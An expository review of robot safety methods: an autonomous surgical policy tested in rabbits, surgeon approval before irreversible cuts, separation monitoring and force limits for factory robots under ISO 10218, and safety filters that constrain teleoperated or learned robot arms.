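A learned policy did make the decisive cut in a different operation, in September 2026. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), two robot arms removed the appendix from live rabbits. The policy had learned from 849 recordings of surgery on four other rabbits, made with sensors on the surgeon's hand-held instruments. It cut with an electric current that burns through tissue. A surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the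 operation it was in, and could take over at any moment.

The policy completed the operation in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, the arm started in an awkward position and an automatic limit stopped it before the policy could act, so people finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. While the policy was in control, the instruments pushed at most 0.84 mm sideways at the openings in the abdominal wall. The automatic limit was 5 mm, and the arms exceeded it that day only when people were steering. Three operations are too few to estimate how often the policy would injure an animal.

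Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must be trained on live tissue. Their evidence is that training first on dead rabbits made almost no difference once they had all the live recordings. That result does not show how a policy trained only on dead tissue would perform in a live animal.

Their work is also a reason to be careful with figures such as SRT-H's 97%. In simulation, as they let more of the policy's image-processing network adapt during training, the policy got steadily better at predicting the surgeons' recorded movements. But the share of runs in which it pushed dangerously hard at an opening rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital that approved the version with the lowest prediction error would have chosen the most dangerous one.

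### Levels of autonomy

Researchers describe how a surgeon and robot divide work on a scale from 0 to 5, which Yang and colleagues first proposed. The definitions below follow *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* for level 0 and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* for levels 1 to 5. Most examples come from *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*.

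| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon does everything without a robot | Conventional keyhole surgery |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement of the robot | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | The robot carries out a specific subtask under supervision | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot performs whole tasks while the surgeon oversees it and can intervene | TSolution One, which mills bone |
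| 4: high autonomy | The robot performs complete procedures with minimal intervention | None among the robots reviewed |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot operates without human involvement | None |

SRT-H fits level 3 best, because it chose and carried out a series of steps itself. It does not reach level 4 because it did only part of an operation. The rabbit system is closer to level 2, since the surgeon chose each phase.

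Hospitals mostly use robots at level 1. Of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023, 86% were at that level and 6% were at level 3. But raters disagree about the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the settings or the plan.

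AquaBeam and bone-milling robots show what role regulators have so far accepted for surgeons when a machine does the cutting. With AquaBeam, the surgeon defines the treatment plan and the robot carries it out within narrow limits. In bone milling, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy before the robot starts, which works well because bone keeps its shape. A gallbladder shifts and stretches as soon as an instrument pulls on it, so a surgeon cannot approve an exact cutting path before the operation.

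### Approval before an irreversible cut

A surgeon could instead approve each step as it comes up. SRT-H's named steps would make this easy, and the rabbit trial shows why someone should do it. Yee and colleagues built software to recognise the phase of the operation from video. In a test on a dead rabbit, it typically jumped to the final phase, the cut, within 10.6 seconds, and it could not go back to an earlier phase. In the live animals, it identified the same phase as the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon's keypresses kept this serious error from reaching the policy.

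But the surgeon had little time to inspect anything. The three completed runs lasted 14.7 to 34.2 seconds and each had four phases, so a phase took about 4 to 9 seconds on average.

The surgeon also approves a step too early to check the cut itself. When the surgeon approves "cut left tube", the scissors may still be several centimetres away, so the surgeon can check that the clips are in place but not where the blades will close. After approval, the tube may slip, or a blade tip may catch the artery behind it.

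The delays that Yee and colleagues measured give an idea of whether the surgeon could still stop the movement at that point. The endoscope image was 55 ms old, and the arm followed its commands with a delay of 85 ms plus a further lag of 205 ms. Suppose the surgeon reacts in 230 ms and the arm finishes moving to its last commanded position. After the first sign of an error, an arm moving at speed v travels

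v × (0.055 + 0.230 + 0.085 + 0.205) s = v × 0.575 s

At 50 mm/s, the speed limit in the rabbit trial, the distance is 29 mm. At 5 mm/s it is still 2.9 mm, and the cystic duct is only a few millimetres wide. Brakes could shorten the distance, but a surgeon who has to judge whether a movement is wrong will need more than 230 ms.

The veto therefore has to come before the cutting movement starts. One way to do this would be to split the step in two. The robot would place the open blades around the tube and hold still, which is safe if the clips are on. The surgeon would inspect the position and then approve only the closing of the blades. In a breathing patient, the approval would have to expire within a second or so, because the tube might otherwise move before the blades close.

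Having a surgeon inspect the clips before each of the procedure's two cuts would add only 20 seconds, at ten seconds per inspection. Asking for approval of all 17 steps would take longer and might work less well. Most of those steps are easy to repeat if they go wrong, and a surgeon who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may approve a dangerous cut out of habit. The surgeon can also examine the clips when SRT-H pauses to change tools, since someone has to fit the scissors before the robot can cut.

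Automatic checks can support this decision but cannot replace it. In the rabbit trial, the current flowed only if all of five conditions held:

- the policy's output exceeded a threshold
- the policy asked for current twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument had closed
- the system was armed
- an interlock under the operator's control allowed it

The second condition filters out a single stray command, and the third prevents the instrument from firing with its jaws open. But jaws that have closed on the wrong tissue also satisfy the first three conditions. The policy then applied current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal, which is long enough for a surgeon to interrupt it and limit a burn in the wrong place, but interrupting would not reverse the damage already done.

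The surgeon has no comparable moment to approve how hard the robot pulls on tissue, because the force changes throughout the procedure. Someone therefore has to set a maximum force in advance, and the robot has to keep to it automatically.

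## Robots that slow down or stop when a person comes near

Factories rely on automatic limits to protect workers who share a space with a robot arm. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops so that it is no longer moving by the time that person reaches it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch someone but keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. Both methods work even if the person has not noticed the robot.

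### How much distance the robot needs

A common arrangement uses a laser scanner that sweeps the area around the robot just above the floor. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two factory cells of this kind, each consisting of a robot, its equipment and the space around it. The scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field ended 1.5 m from the robot and the warning field ended at 2.5 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 m away.

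The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person can cross it. The minimum distance S is

S = v_h · (T_r + T_b) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h · (T_r + T_b) is the person's approach. They walk at speed v_h while the system reacts, which takes T_r, and while the robot brakes, which takes T_b.
- v_r · T_r is the distance the robot travels towards the person at speed v_r before it begins to brake.
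- B is the robot's braking distance.
- C is a reach allowance, for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the field before the sensor detects the person.
- Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers commonly assume, and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the robot brakes in 0.3 s over 0.15 m, and the allowances C and Z add up to 0.2 m. The table compares this system with a person who stops the robot by hand, using the average and slow reaction times from Sugimoto's 1984 experiment.

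| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Person's approach | Robot's travel before braking | Braking and allowances | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.35 m | 1.1 m |
| Person, average | 0.53 s | 1.33 m | 0.53 m | 0.35 m | 2.2 m |
| Person, slow | 1.42 s | 2.75 m | 1.42 m | 0.35 m | 4.5 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance, because the person and the robot keep moving towards each other. A circular field around the robot would have to cover about 17 times as much floor space for the slow person as for the automatic system.

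The formula also determines how fast the robot may move when someone is nearby. With the same brakes, the robot in the example needs 2.1 m of separation at 2 m/s and 0.7 m at 0.5 m/s. If a person is 0.8 m away, the robot may move at up to about 0.65 m/s. If the person is closer than 0.36 m, the robot has to stand still, because the person could cover 0.16 m before the system reacted and the allowances add 0.20 m.

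### A faster reaction on an ordinary arm

At MIT, Rossano, Lasota and Shah (2014) added this kind of speed control to a standard industrial robot without changing its hardware. Their system, described in *Toward safe close-proximity human-robot interaction with standard industrial robots*, works out the arm's position from its joint angles, measures where the person is and adjusts the arm's speed to the distance between them. The researchers wanted a method that could make the millions of industrial robots already in use safe to work beside.

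The system's latency was below 9.64 ms with 95% probability, below 11.10 ms with 99% and below 14.08 ms with 99.99%. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 cm in 14 ms. But a shorter reaction time does not make the robot brake faster, so in the example above, cutting the reaction time from 100 to 14 ms would reduce the required distance only from 1.09 m to 0.87 m.

A latency that holds 99.99% of the time can also be exceeded. If the system measured the distance 100 times a second, a slower response would occur about once every 100 seconds, and the published percentages do not show how slow it could be. Engineers who use the formula to protect people need to know the longest possible reaction time or include an automatic stop for late responses.

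### Checking every step before taking it

A robot that stops whenever someone enters its field wastes time if that person is nowhere near its next movement. In Munich, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, tested a method that lets the robot keep working for as long as it can still stop in time. Their controller repeats these steps every 2 ms:

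1. It plans the next short piece of movement, followed by a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could pass through during that movement and stop.
3. It calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm is at rest, assuming that any part of their body may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot makes the movement. If they do, it carries out the stop that it checked one step earlier.

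The robot always has a stop ready that it has already calculated to be safe. The calculation allows 12 ms for delays in the cameras, software and controller. The robot also stops if it detects a sensor fault or cannot be certain that it has detected everyone nearby. These measures guarantee only that the arm will be at rest when a person touches it, so someone can still walk into it and bump their head.

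Pereira and colleagues compared this method with a plain stop zone in an experiment with 28 people aged 22 to 30. Each participant fetched the pieces of a children's jigsaw one at a time from the base of a moving arm and put them together at a nearby table. The robot used the verified method with 15 participants and, with the other 13, stopped whenever they came within 37 cm of its work area. Everyone did 12 trials over three days.

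The verified method cut the robot's median idle time by 36%, from 57 to 36 seconds per trial. The advantage was about as large on the last day as on the first. One participant said they tried to take pieces from one side when the robot moved to the other side, which would not have helped with the plain stop zone.

The participants did not work significantly faster with the verified method, taking a median of 137 seconds compared with 129 seconds with the stop zone. The two groups felt equally safe after one trial, but after 12 trials the group with the stop zone felt safer. An employer who chose the more efficient method could gain robot time while workers felt less safe, and a one-day test would not have revealed the difference in how safe they felt.

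The experiment was easier for the robot than factory work. The arm moved at no more than 0.43 m/s, did no real task and could not trap anyone. Infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the participants' bodies. The mathematical guarantee depends on the assumed speed of 2 m/s and on the camera measurements, so a factory would need sensors that locate unmarked people just as reliably.

### Making contact gentle enough

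Keeping a robot away from people is impractical when both have to handle the same part. With power and force limiting, engineers choose a maximum contact force for each part of the body and work out how fast the robot may move without exceeding it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the calculation, which treats the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of

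E = F² / (2k)

The energy of the collision depends on the masses of both the robot and the body part, because a hand that is free to move gives way. If m_r is the effective mass of the robot (how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact) and m_h that of the body part, the combined mass μ follows from

1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Setting the collision energy, ½ · μ · v², equal to E gives the highest permitted speed:

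v = F / √(μ · k)

As an invented example, suppose the force limit is 100 N, the hand has a stiffness of 50 N/mm and an effective mass of 1 kg, and the robot's effective mass is 5 kg. The robot may then move at up to 0.49 m/s. If the hand is resting against a table, it cannot give way, so the table's mass in effect adds to the hand's. The calculation then uses only the robot's mass, and the permitted speed falls to 0.20 m/s. A heavier arm matters mainly when the hand is trapped. Raising the robot's effective mass to 20 kg lowers the limit slightly for a free hand, to 0.46 m/s, but halves it for a trapped one, to 0.10 m/s.

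A robot that always assumed the worst case would move slowly even in open space. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents SARA shield, software that allows more contact energy when the person has room to move away. In pendulum tests, the contact energy stayed within the limit for every mass tested. At higher speeds it was far below the limit, and the developers suspected that they were wrong to treat the contact as a perfect spring. The error was on the safe side in these tests, but it is a reason to measure real contacts as well as calculate them.

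### Hitting volunteers to find the limits

Researchers obtain these limits by pressing or striking volunteers with instruments that imitate a robot. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) describes such tests at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, Germany. Roland Behrens, who led the project, wanted models to predict when a collision would cause pain, a bruise or swelling. At the time, keeping contact below the onset of pain seemed too strict because it would make robots slow and less useful.

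ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work with people, led later researchers to base contact limits on the onset of pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports tests of impacts and pinching on 112 volunteers, which produced limits for 29 places on the body.

People differ widely in how much force they can take before it hurts. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* gives results for 40 men at 29 places on the body. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N (standard deviation 17 N) at the most sensitive place to 107 N (standard deviation 66 N) at the least sensitive. The average maximum force the men could bear ranged from 90 to 430 N. If a robot's force limit were set at the average pain threshold, contact at that force would hurt about half of people.

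Someone therefore has to decide what share of workers a limit should protect from pain. The model based on the 112 volunteers can calculate a limit for any share, and for any mix of men and women of working age. But pain data cover some people and some types of contact better than others. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) also tested only men, 90 of them, at 15 places on the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that most earlier studies measured only pinching or clamping, and that the typical pain threshold for a brief impact is about twice as high.

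Park and colleagues assumed that pain begins before even a mild injury. This is reasonable for a blunt surface, but a sharp tool can cut at a force that would otherwise be harmless. A push of 20 N is below the average pain threshold at every place in the study of 40 men. If the robot applies it through a screwdriver tip with an area of 2 mm², the pressure is

20 N / 0.02 cm² = 1,000 N/cm²

The highest average pressure the men could bear was 529 N/cm². A screwdriver, or worse, a knife, concentrates force on a smaller area than a rubber gripper does, so an arm that is safe with the gripper can injure someone at the same speed and force when it holds one of these tools.

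### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

The new edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers how companies install and use industrial robots, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative (ISO, 2025). An application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. A manufacturer's claim that an arm is safe around people is therefore not enough to show that a company may use it next to them with a particular tool.

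ISO published this edition in February 2025. It incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, which had supplemented the previous edition since 2016. One clause covers speed and separation monitoring, and another covers power and force limiting. The formula for separation distance is in a normative annex, which is binding, while the contact limits and the method for checking them are in informative annexes, which offer guidance.

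*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes the change as the "normative integration" of ISO/TS 15066. That is true of the requirements in general, but the status of the annexes suggests that a company has more freedom to justify its own contact limits than its own separation formula. ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current after a review in 2022, but marks it for revision.

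The standard applies to industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults. It excludes medical robots, consumer products, places open to the public, and the hazards that arise when an arm moves around on a mobile platform. A company that sells a surgical robot or a humanoid for the home can use the two methods, but this standard does not require it to.

### Lost production and blocked sensors

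Automatic stops slow production. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robot systems, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what robots working with people can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

A larger protective field lets the robot move faster, but more people walk through it on their way elsewhere, and each of them stops the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly so that it can stop in time. Bajrami and colleagues looked for the best compromise by recording where people walked over several shifts. Their software replayed those walks with each possible field and chose the one with the smallest loss:

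loss = c_s · λ + c_p · (1 − v / v_nom)

Here λ is how often the robot would have stopped, v is its permitted speed with that field, and v_nom is its normal speed. c_s is the production time lost to a stop, and c_p is the production time lost to running slowly.

In one cell, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test. The sample is small, and confidentiality agreements cover the data, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from the new fields.

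Some robots stop unnecessarily because their safety systems assume a person will keep walking at a constant speed and so cannot accurately predict how close that person will come, according to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes an alternative that also uses the person's acceleration. The researchers tested two versions on a real robot arm, and the one that mainly adjusted the robot's speed strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other.

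All of these systems depend on a sensor detecting the person, and a stack of boxes may hide someone from a camera. If the system detects that its view is blocked, it can stop the robot, as the Munich controller does, but this causes more interruptions. If it instead treats the hidden area as empty floor, the robot will keep moving. The camera that Bajrami and colleagues used could not cause this failure, because it only collected data and the laser scanner still triggered the stops.

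Separation monitoring also relies on the robot being safe once it stops, but a humanoid may fall over. If a robot arm has already pinned someone's hand against a table, stopping the arm does not free the hand. Someone may have to move the arm by hand, and ISO 10218-2 includes requirements for moving a robot without drive power.

### People who startle

Even a robot that moves slowly enough to be harmless can startle someone into jerking their hand into the arm's path or against a sharp tool. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied how often a robot startled 29 participants. The participants sat at a table and answered quiz questions on a tablet, which kept them about as busy as assembly work would. A robot arm moved around behind the tablet, then suddenly approached and stopped between 0 and 25 cm in front of the tablet.

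The arm approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two people independently watched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as a twitch, a freeze, a rapid blink or a movement away from the arm, and their judgments agreed closely. The researchers used the results to estimate how likely an involuntary movement was at each combination of speed and distance. In the faster trials, the closest approaches were also the fastest, so it is hard to tell how much speed and distance each contributed.

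Participants startled most at the first approach, which they did not expect. Kirschner and colleagues left those reactions out of their estimates because people knew about the later approaches. This makes the estimates more consistent, but it also makes them understate the risk to a new worker, a visitor or anyone who has forgotten that the robot is there.

The team then built a speed limiter intended to keep the chance of an involuntary movement at or below 15%, and tested it on 11 other people. The arm slowed more the closer it came:

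| Closest distance to the tablet | Arm speed | Approaches with signs of startle, by each observer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% and 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% and 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% and 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% and 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% and 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% and 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues count this as a success at five of the six distances, but by the first observer's count, the limiter missed its target at 5 cm as well. At the closest distance, the arm came within about 4 cm of the participants' fingertips. It moved at only 3 cm/s and still startled at least a quarter of them, so slowing it further would probably not have solved the problem. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants.

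All of these distances are shorter than the 36 cm at which the robot in the separation example must stand still. Startle reactions close to a moving arm are therefore mainly a problem with power and force limiting, which allows the robot to come that near. An employer could reduce these reactions by showing new workers how the arm moves before they start work and by keeping its resting position away from their hands.

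### The work that remains for people

Both methods depend on decisions people make before the robot starts. Engineers begin with a risk assessment of who might come near the robot, which parts of the body it could hit or trap, and how severe the injuries could be. Under the new edition of ISO 10218, they should also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker leaning over the scanner's field to pick up a dropped part.

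Risk assessment is slow and partly a matter of judgement. In the German survey, 43.8% of the problems that companies reported when introducing such robots concerned it. Bajrami and colleagues give engineers data for the assessment but leave the decision to them. The software only proposes a field, and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone changes the cell. The two companies would not have allowed the test in a working cell without this review.

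Engineers then set the limits and check that the finished cell stays within them. For separation monitoring, they need to know how long the robot takes to stop. For power and force limiting, they measure the force and pressure of a contact. Behrens told Demaitre that companies could do this only when a cell was almost finished, and had to do it again if they changed the robot's program.

Having to repeat the checks discourages improvements as well as careless changes. Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to try their method, partly because of worries about data protection. Even those two were reluctant to modify a safety design that had already passed its tests, since any change required a new risk assessment. Only 32% of respondents in the German survey thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

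Learned policies make the checks harder. When an arm follows a fixed path, an engineer can find the places where it might trap a hand and measure the contact there. No one can check in advance every movement a learned policy might produce, as with Ace's table-tennis returns. The engineer can instead test the worst contact possible at a given speed and force, but the robot then has to stay within those limits whatever movement the policy produces.

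## A safety filter at an electrical panel

A safety filter is software that keeps a robot within its limits, whatever a policy or an operator commands. It checks each movement command just before the command reaches the motors. If the command would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the closest one that would not. A filter can remove just the part of a movement that leads towards a hazard and leave the rest unchanged, whereas a failure detector only raises an alarm, and the systems that protect factory workers slow or stop the whole arm.

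Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, on a task where a few centimetres matter. Electrical workers often have to operate one switch beside others of the same type, near equipment that may be live. Sending a robot keeps the worker away from electric shocks and arc flashes, which are explosive discharges through the air. But a person who steers the robot through a headset sees less than a worker at the panel and may hit a neighbouring switch.

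### Two switches and a map

The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with a rigid 3D-printed tool on its right wrist. It stood in front of two wall-mounted switches with the power off. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved their hands, and the robot's arms copied them at about 50 commands a second. Before the robot moved, the team made a map of what it had to avoid:

1. The camera in the robot's head recorded about 900 colour and depth images, which took half a minute.
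2. Someone marked the cabinets, handles and nearby wall areas in the image.
3. Software fitted a flat plane to each cabinet front and wall area and turned it into a box. Each cabinet box had a fixed size and reached 2 cm in front of the plane, so that it enclosed the handle.
4. The operator chose a target switch, and the software removed that switch's box so that the tool could reach it.
5. The other switch and two areas of wall remained as forbidden boxes, and the map could not change after that.

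The filter then had to keep the tool at least 5 cm from every forbidden box. It calculated the tool's position from the joint angles, so it did not have to wait for a new image. If the tool reached the 5 cm boundary and the operator kept pushing towards the box, the arm returned to its starting position and stayed there until the operator recalibrated it and told it to resume.

### How a distance becomes a speed limit

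The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit and restricts how fast that distance may shrink. In one dimension, the tool can only move straight towards the forbidden switch or away from it. Let d be the distance between them. The distance left before the boundary is

h = d − 50 mm

Stopping the tool only when h reaches zero would be too late, because an arm cannot stop instantly. The permitted approach speed v therefore falls as the tool gets closer:

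v ≤ a · (d − 50 mm)

The gain, a, determines how early the tool has to slow down. With a = 2 per second, the tool may approach the switch at up to 200 mm/s when it is 150 mm away and up to 50 mm/s when it is 75 mm away, but it may not move closer than 50 mm. If the operator commands a steady 120 mm/s, the filter changes nothing until the tool is 110 mm from the switch. The filter never changes commands to move away.

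If the operator pushes forward as fast as the filter permits, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to itself:

h(t) = h(0) · e^(−a·t)

A tool that starts 150 mm away has 100 mm left before the boundary. That gap shrinks to 13.5 mm after one second and 1.8 mm after two, but the tool never crosses the boundary. This is the core of the safety proof, and it holds as long as the distance is correct and the arm moves exactly as commanded.

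The real filter controls 14 arm joints. It looks for the joint speeds u that differ least from the operator's command, u_nom:

minimise ½ · ‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to a speed limit like the one above for each of the tool's eight corners and each of the three boxes. The filter applies these limits to both the measured and the commanded position of the arm, which makes 48 of them. Solving the whole problem takes about half a millisecond.

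Liu and colleagues used a gain of about 17.5 per second, much higher than in the example. A tool moving at 200 mm/s can then keep that speed until it is 61 mm from the switch, instead of 150 mm. The higher gain leaves the operator free for longer but makes the filter more sensitive to delay.

Suppose the filter calculates with a position that is 43 ms old. At 200 mm/s, the tool has moved

200 mm/s × 0.043 s = 8.6 mm

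in the meantime. When the filter calculates with 150 mm, the true distance is 141.4 mm, and the limit should be 183 mm/s instead of 200. The error shrinks as the tool slows down, so a gain of 2 still keeps it from crossing the boundary. In this simplified model, the tool stays on the safe side if the gain and the delay T satisfy

a · T ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

The product is 0.09 with a gain of 2 but 0.75 with a gain of 17.5. With the higher gain, a tool that arrived at 200 mm/s would overshoot by about 3 mm. A person's delay of 230 ms would require a gain of 1.6 or less.

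### Twelve attempts

The operator made six attempts from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator first tried to use the target switch and then deliberately steered the tool towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and the arm returned automatically in 11 of the 12 attempts. The operator used the target switch successfully in ten. Both failures came on the sixth attempt from each position, when the operator made the other switch the target and could not reach it properly with a tool on the right arm.

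The filter altered the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles at one robot position and 26.78% at a second, where the robot stood closer to the wall and the tool started 12 cm from the forbidden box instead of 28 cm. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the operator's skill.

The filter took 5.5 to 5.7 ms per cycle on average. Its slowest cycle took 22.2 ms, slightly longer than the 20 ms between commands. When the filter had no acceptable command ready in time, the arm held its position, so a slow calculation made the arm pause rather than move unchecked.

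The arm lagged slightly behind its commands, so the measured distance to the forbidden box fell as low as 49.04 mm. This is the distance to the box on the map. If the camera had placed the box 2 cm too far back, the tool would have come 2 cm closer to the real switch, but the recorded distance would have been the same.

In the attempt without an automatic return, the arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the forbidden box, to a place where the software's geometry check failed. The software could not calculate speed limits there, so it held the arm still. Because the arm did not move, the check kept failing for 3,069 cycles, until the operator requested a manual return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a hold has no time limit or automatic recovery. Most holds were harmless, and 148 of the 158 lasted no more than two cycles.

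The automatic return had a weakness too. At one position the team considered, the arm's starting point was only 4.9 cm from the forbidden box, already inside the boundary, and returning there did not visibly move the tool away from the switch. The team moved the robot back and added a check that the starting point is at least 10 cm from the box.

Liu and colleagues did not repeat these attempts without the filter, so the results do not show how often the operator would have hit the wrong switch by accident. They compared performance with and without the filter only in simulation, where a G1 had to press a button with its index finger while avoiding two forbidden buttons beside it. Some runs included deliberate steering errors. The robot pressed the button safely in five of nine runs without the filter and in all nine with it.

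The simulated filter had two rules that the filter on the real robot lacked. Only the fingertip could touch the target, and the finger had to stay centred and withdraw straight. A version that exempted the whole target from protection, as the real one did, let the middle finger press against the guard around the button with 8 to 9 N of force.

### When the panel has moved

A fixed map goes out of date when the panel or the robot moves. Liu and colleagues tested this in four more runs of the simulated button task. They moved the panel and gave the filter either the old map or a corrected one. The button triggered after 10 mm of travel.

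| Change to the panel | Button travel with the old map | Button travel with the corrected map |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted 30 mm sideways | 16.6 mm | 18.0 mm |
| Rotated by 5 degrees | Never pressed | 13.5 mm |

No forbidden contact occurred in any run. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in this test, the outdated map caused a missed operation and not unsafe contact, but only two runs used an outdated map. In the one that failed, the software went through every phase of the task, including the press and the withdrawal, although the button had not moved. An operator who relied on those phases would have believed the switch had changed. One American utility's switching procedure requires the worker to verify that the device has moved to the desired position, which would reveal the mistake.

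The danger of an outdated map also depends on the direction of the error. If the forbidden switch is a distance s closer to the tool than the map shows, the filter lets the tool come within 50 mm − s of it. An error of 30 mm leaves a gap of 20 mm, and an error of more than 50 mm allows the tool to hit the switch. A humanoid could cause an error this large by shifting its feet. If it turned 5 degrees after making the map, a switch 60 cm away would be about 5 cm from its mapped position.

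Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how an outdated map affects a safety filter's ability to prevent collisions. A simulated arm had to carry out tasks near an object it was supposed to leave alone. When the object was 25 mm from its mapped position, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, measured as the reduction in collisions. At 50 mm, it kept only 28%.

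### Following a hazard that moves

Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore built a filter that keeps its map up to date. At the start, a vision-language model names the hazard, a detector finds it in the camera images, and software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The software then tracks points on the object from image to image and moves the ellipsoid with them every quarter of a second. The filter protects the object from the arm's wrist and forearm as well as its gripper. Otherwise, a robot reaching for a dish might keep its gripper clear of a glass but knock it over with its forearm.

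The commands came from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's policy. The table gives averages over six simulated conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard. Disturbing the hazard by more than 1 mm counted as a collision.

| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

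In a test with a small physical robot arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. The samples are small, but the difference in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance.

A faster filter would not have prevented many of the remaining collisions. The speed-limit calculation took about 2 ms, and updating the hazard's position five times as often, at every step, brought no measurable benefit. The estimated position was wrong by nearly 5 cm however often the software updated it. When the hazard moved 30 cm, the arm collided in 22.4% of runs with tracking, 18.4% with the simulator's exact positions and shapes, and 30.3% with a map frozen at the start. The frozen-map version also described the hazard differently, so tracking may not account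 for the whole improvement.

In six of the 624 runs in this condition, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name. The filter then guarded a different object, though the speed limits may have been calculated correctly. The average collision rate did not reveal this error.

### Limits stated in words

People could adapt a filter to a new home or task more easily if they could tell it what to avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts limits such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Adding such words to a policy's own instructions can have little effect on its movements.

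The filter relies on a critic, a network that receives the camera images, the arm's position, the stated limit and a proposed movement. It estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the limit, even if it behaves as safely as possible after this movement. The calculation behind it is

V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(s′) }

Here h(s) is the margin left in the present situation s, and s′ is the situation after the next movement. The maximum is over all the movements the robot could make. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid a failure, even if it has not failed yet. When the critic's estimate for a proposed movement is too low, the filter chooses a different movement.

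Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on the same 50 scenes per task with and without it. These are the results of the version that used camera images:

| Task and measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
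| Stacking three blocks: correct blocks picked up | 0% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 52% |

Without the filter, the stacking results are zero because the researchers arranged the blocks so that the robot always reached for a wrong one. The filter was useful there, but in the wiping task it prevented few collisions and left nearly all of the wiping undone. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

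The words did influence the filter. In a separate test of the block-moving task, the researchers steered the arm first towards a forbidden object and then towards one that the instruction did not mention. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the unmentioned one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from unmentioned ones.

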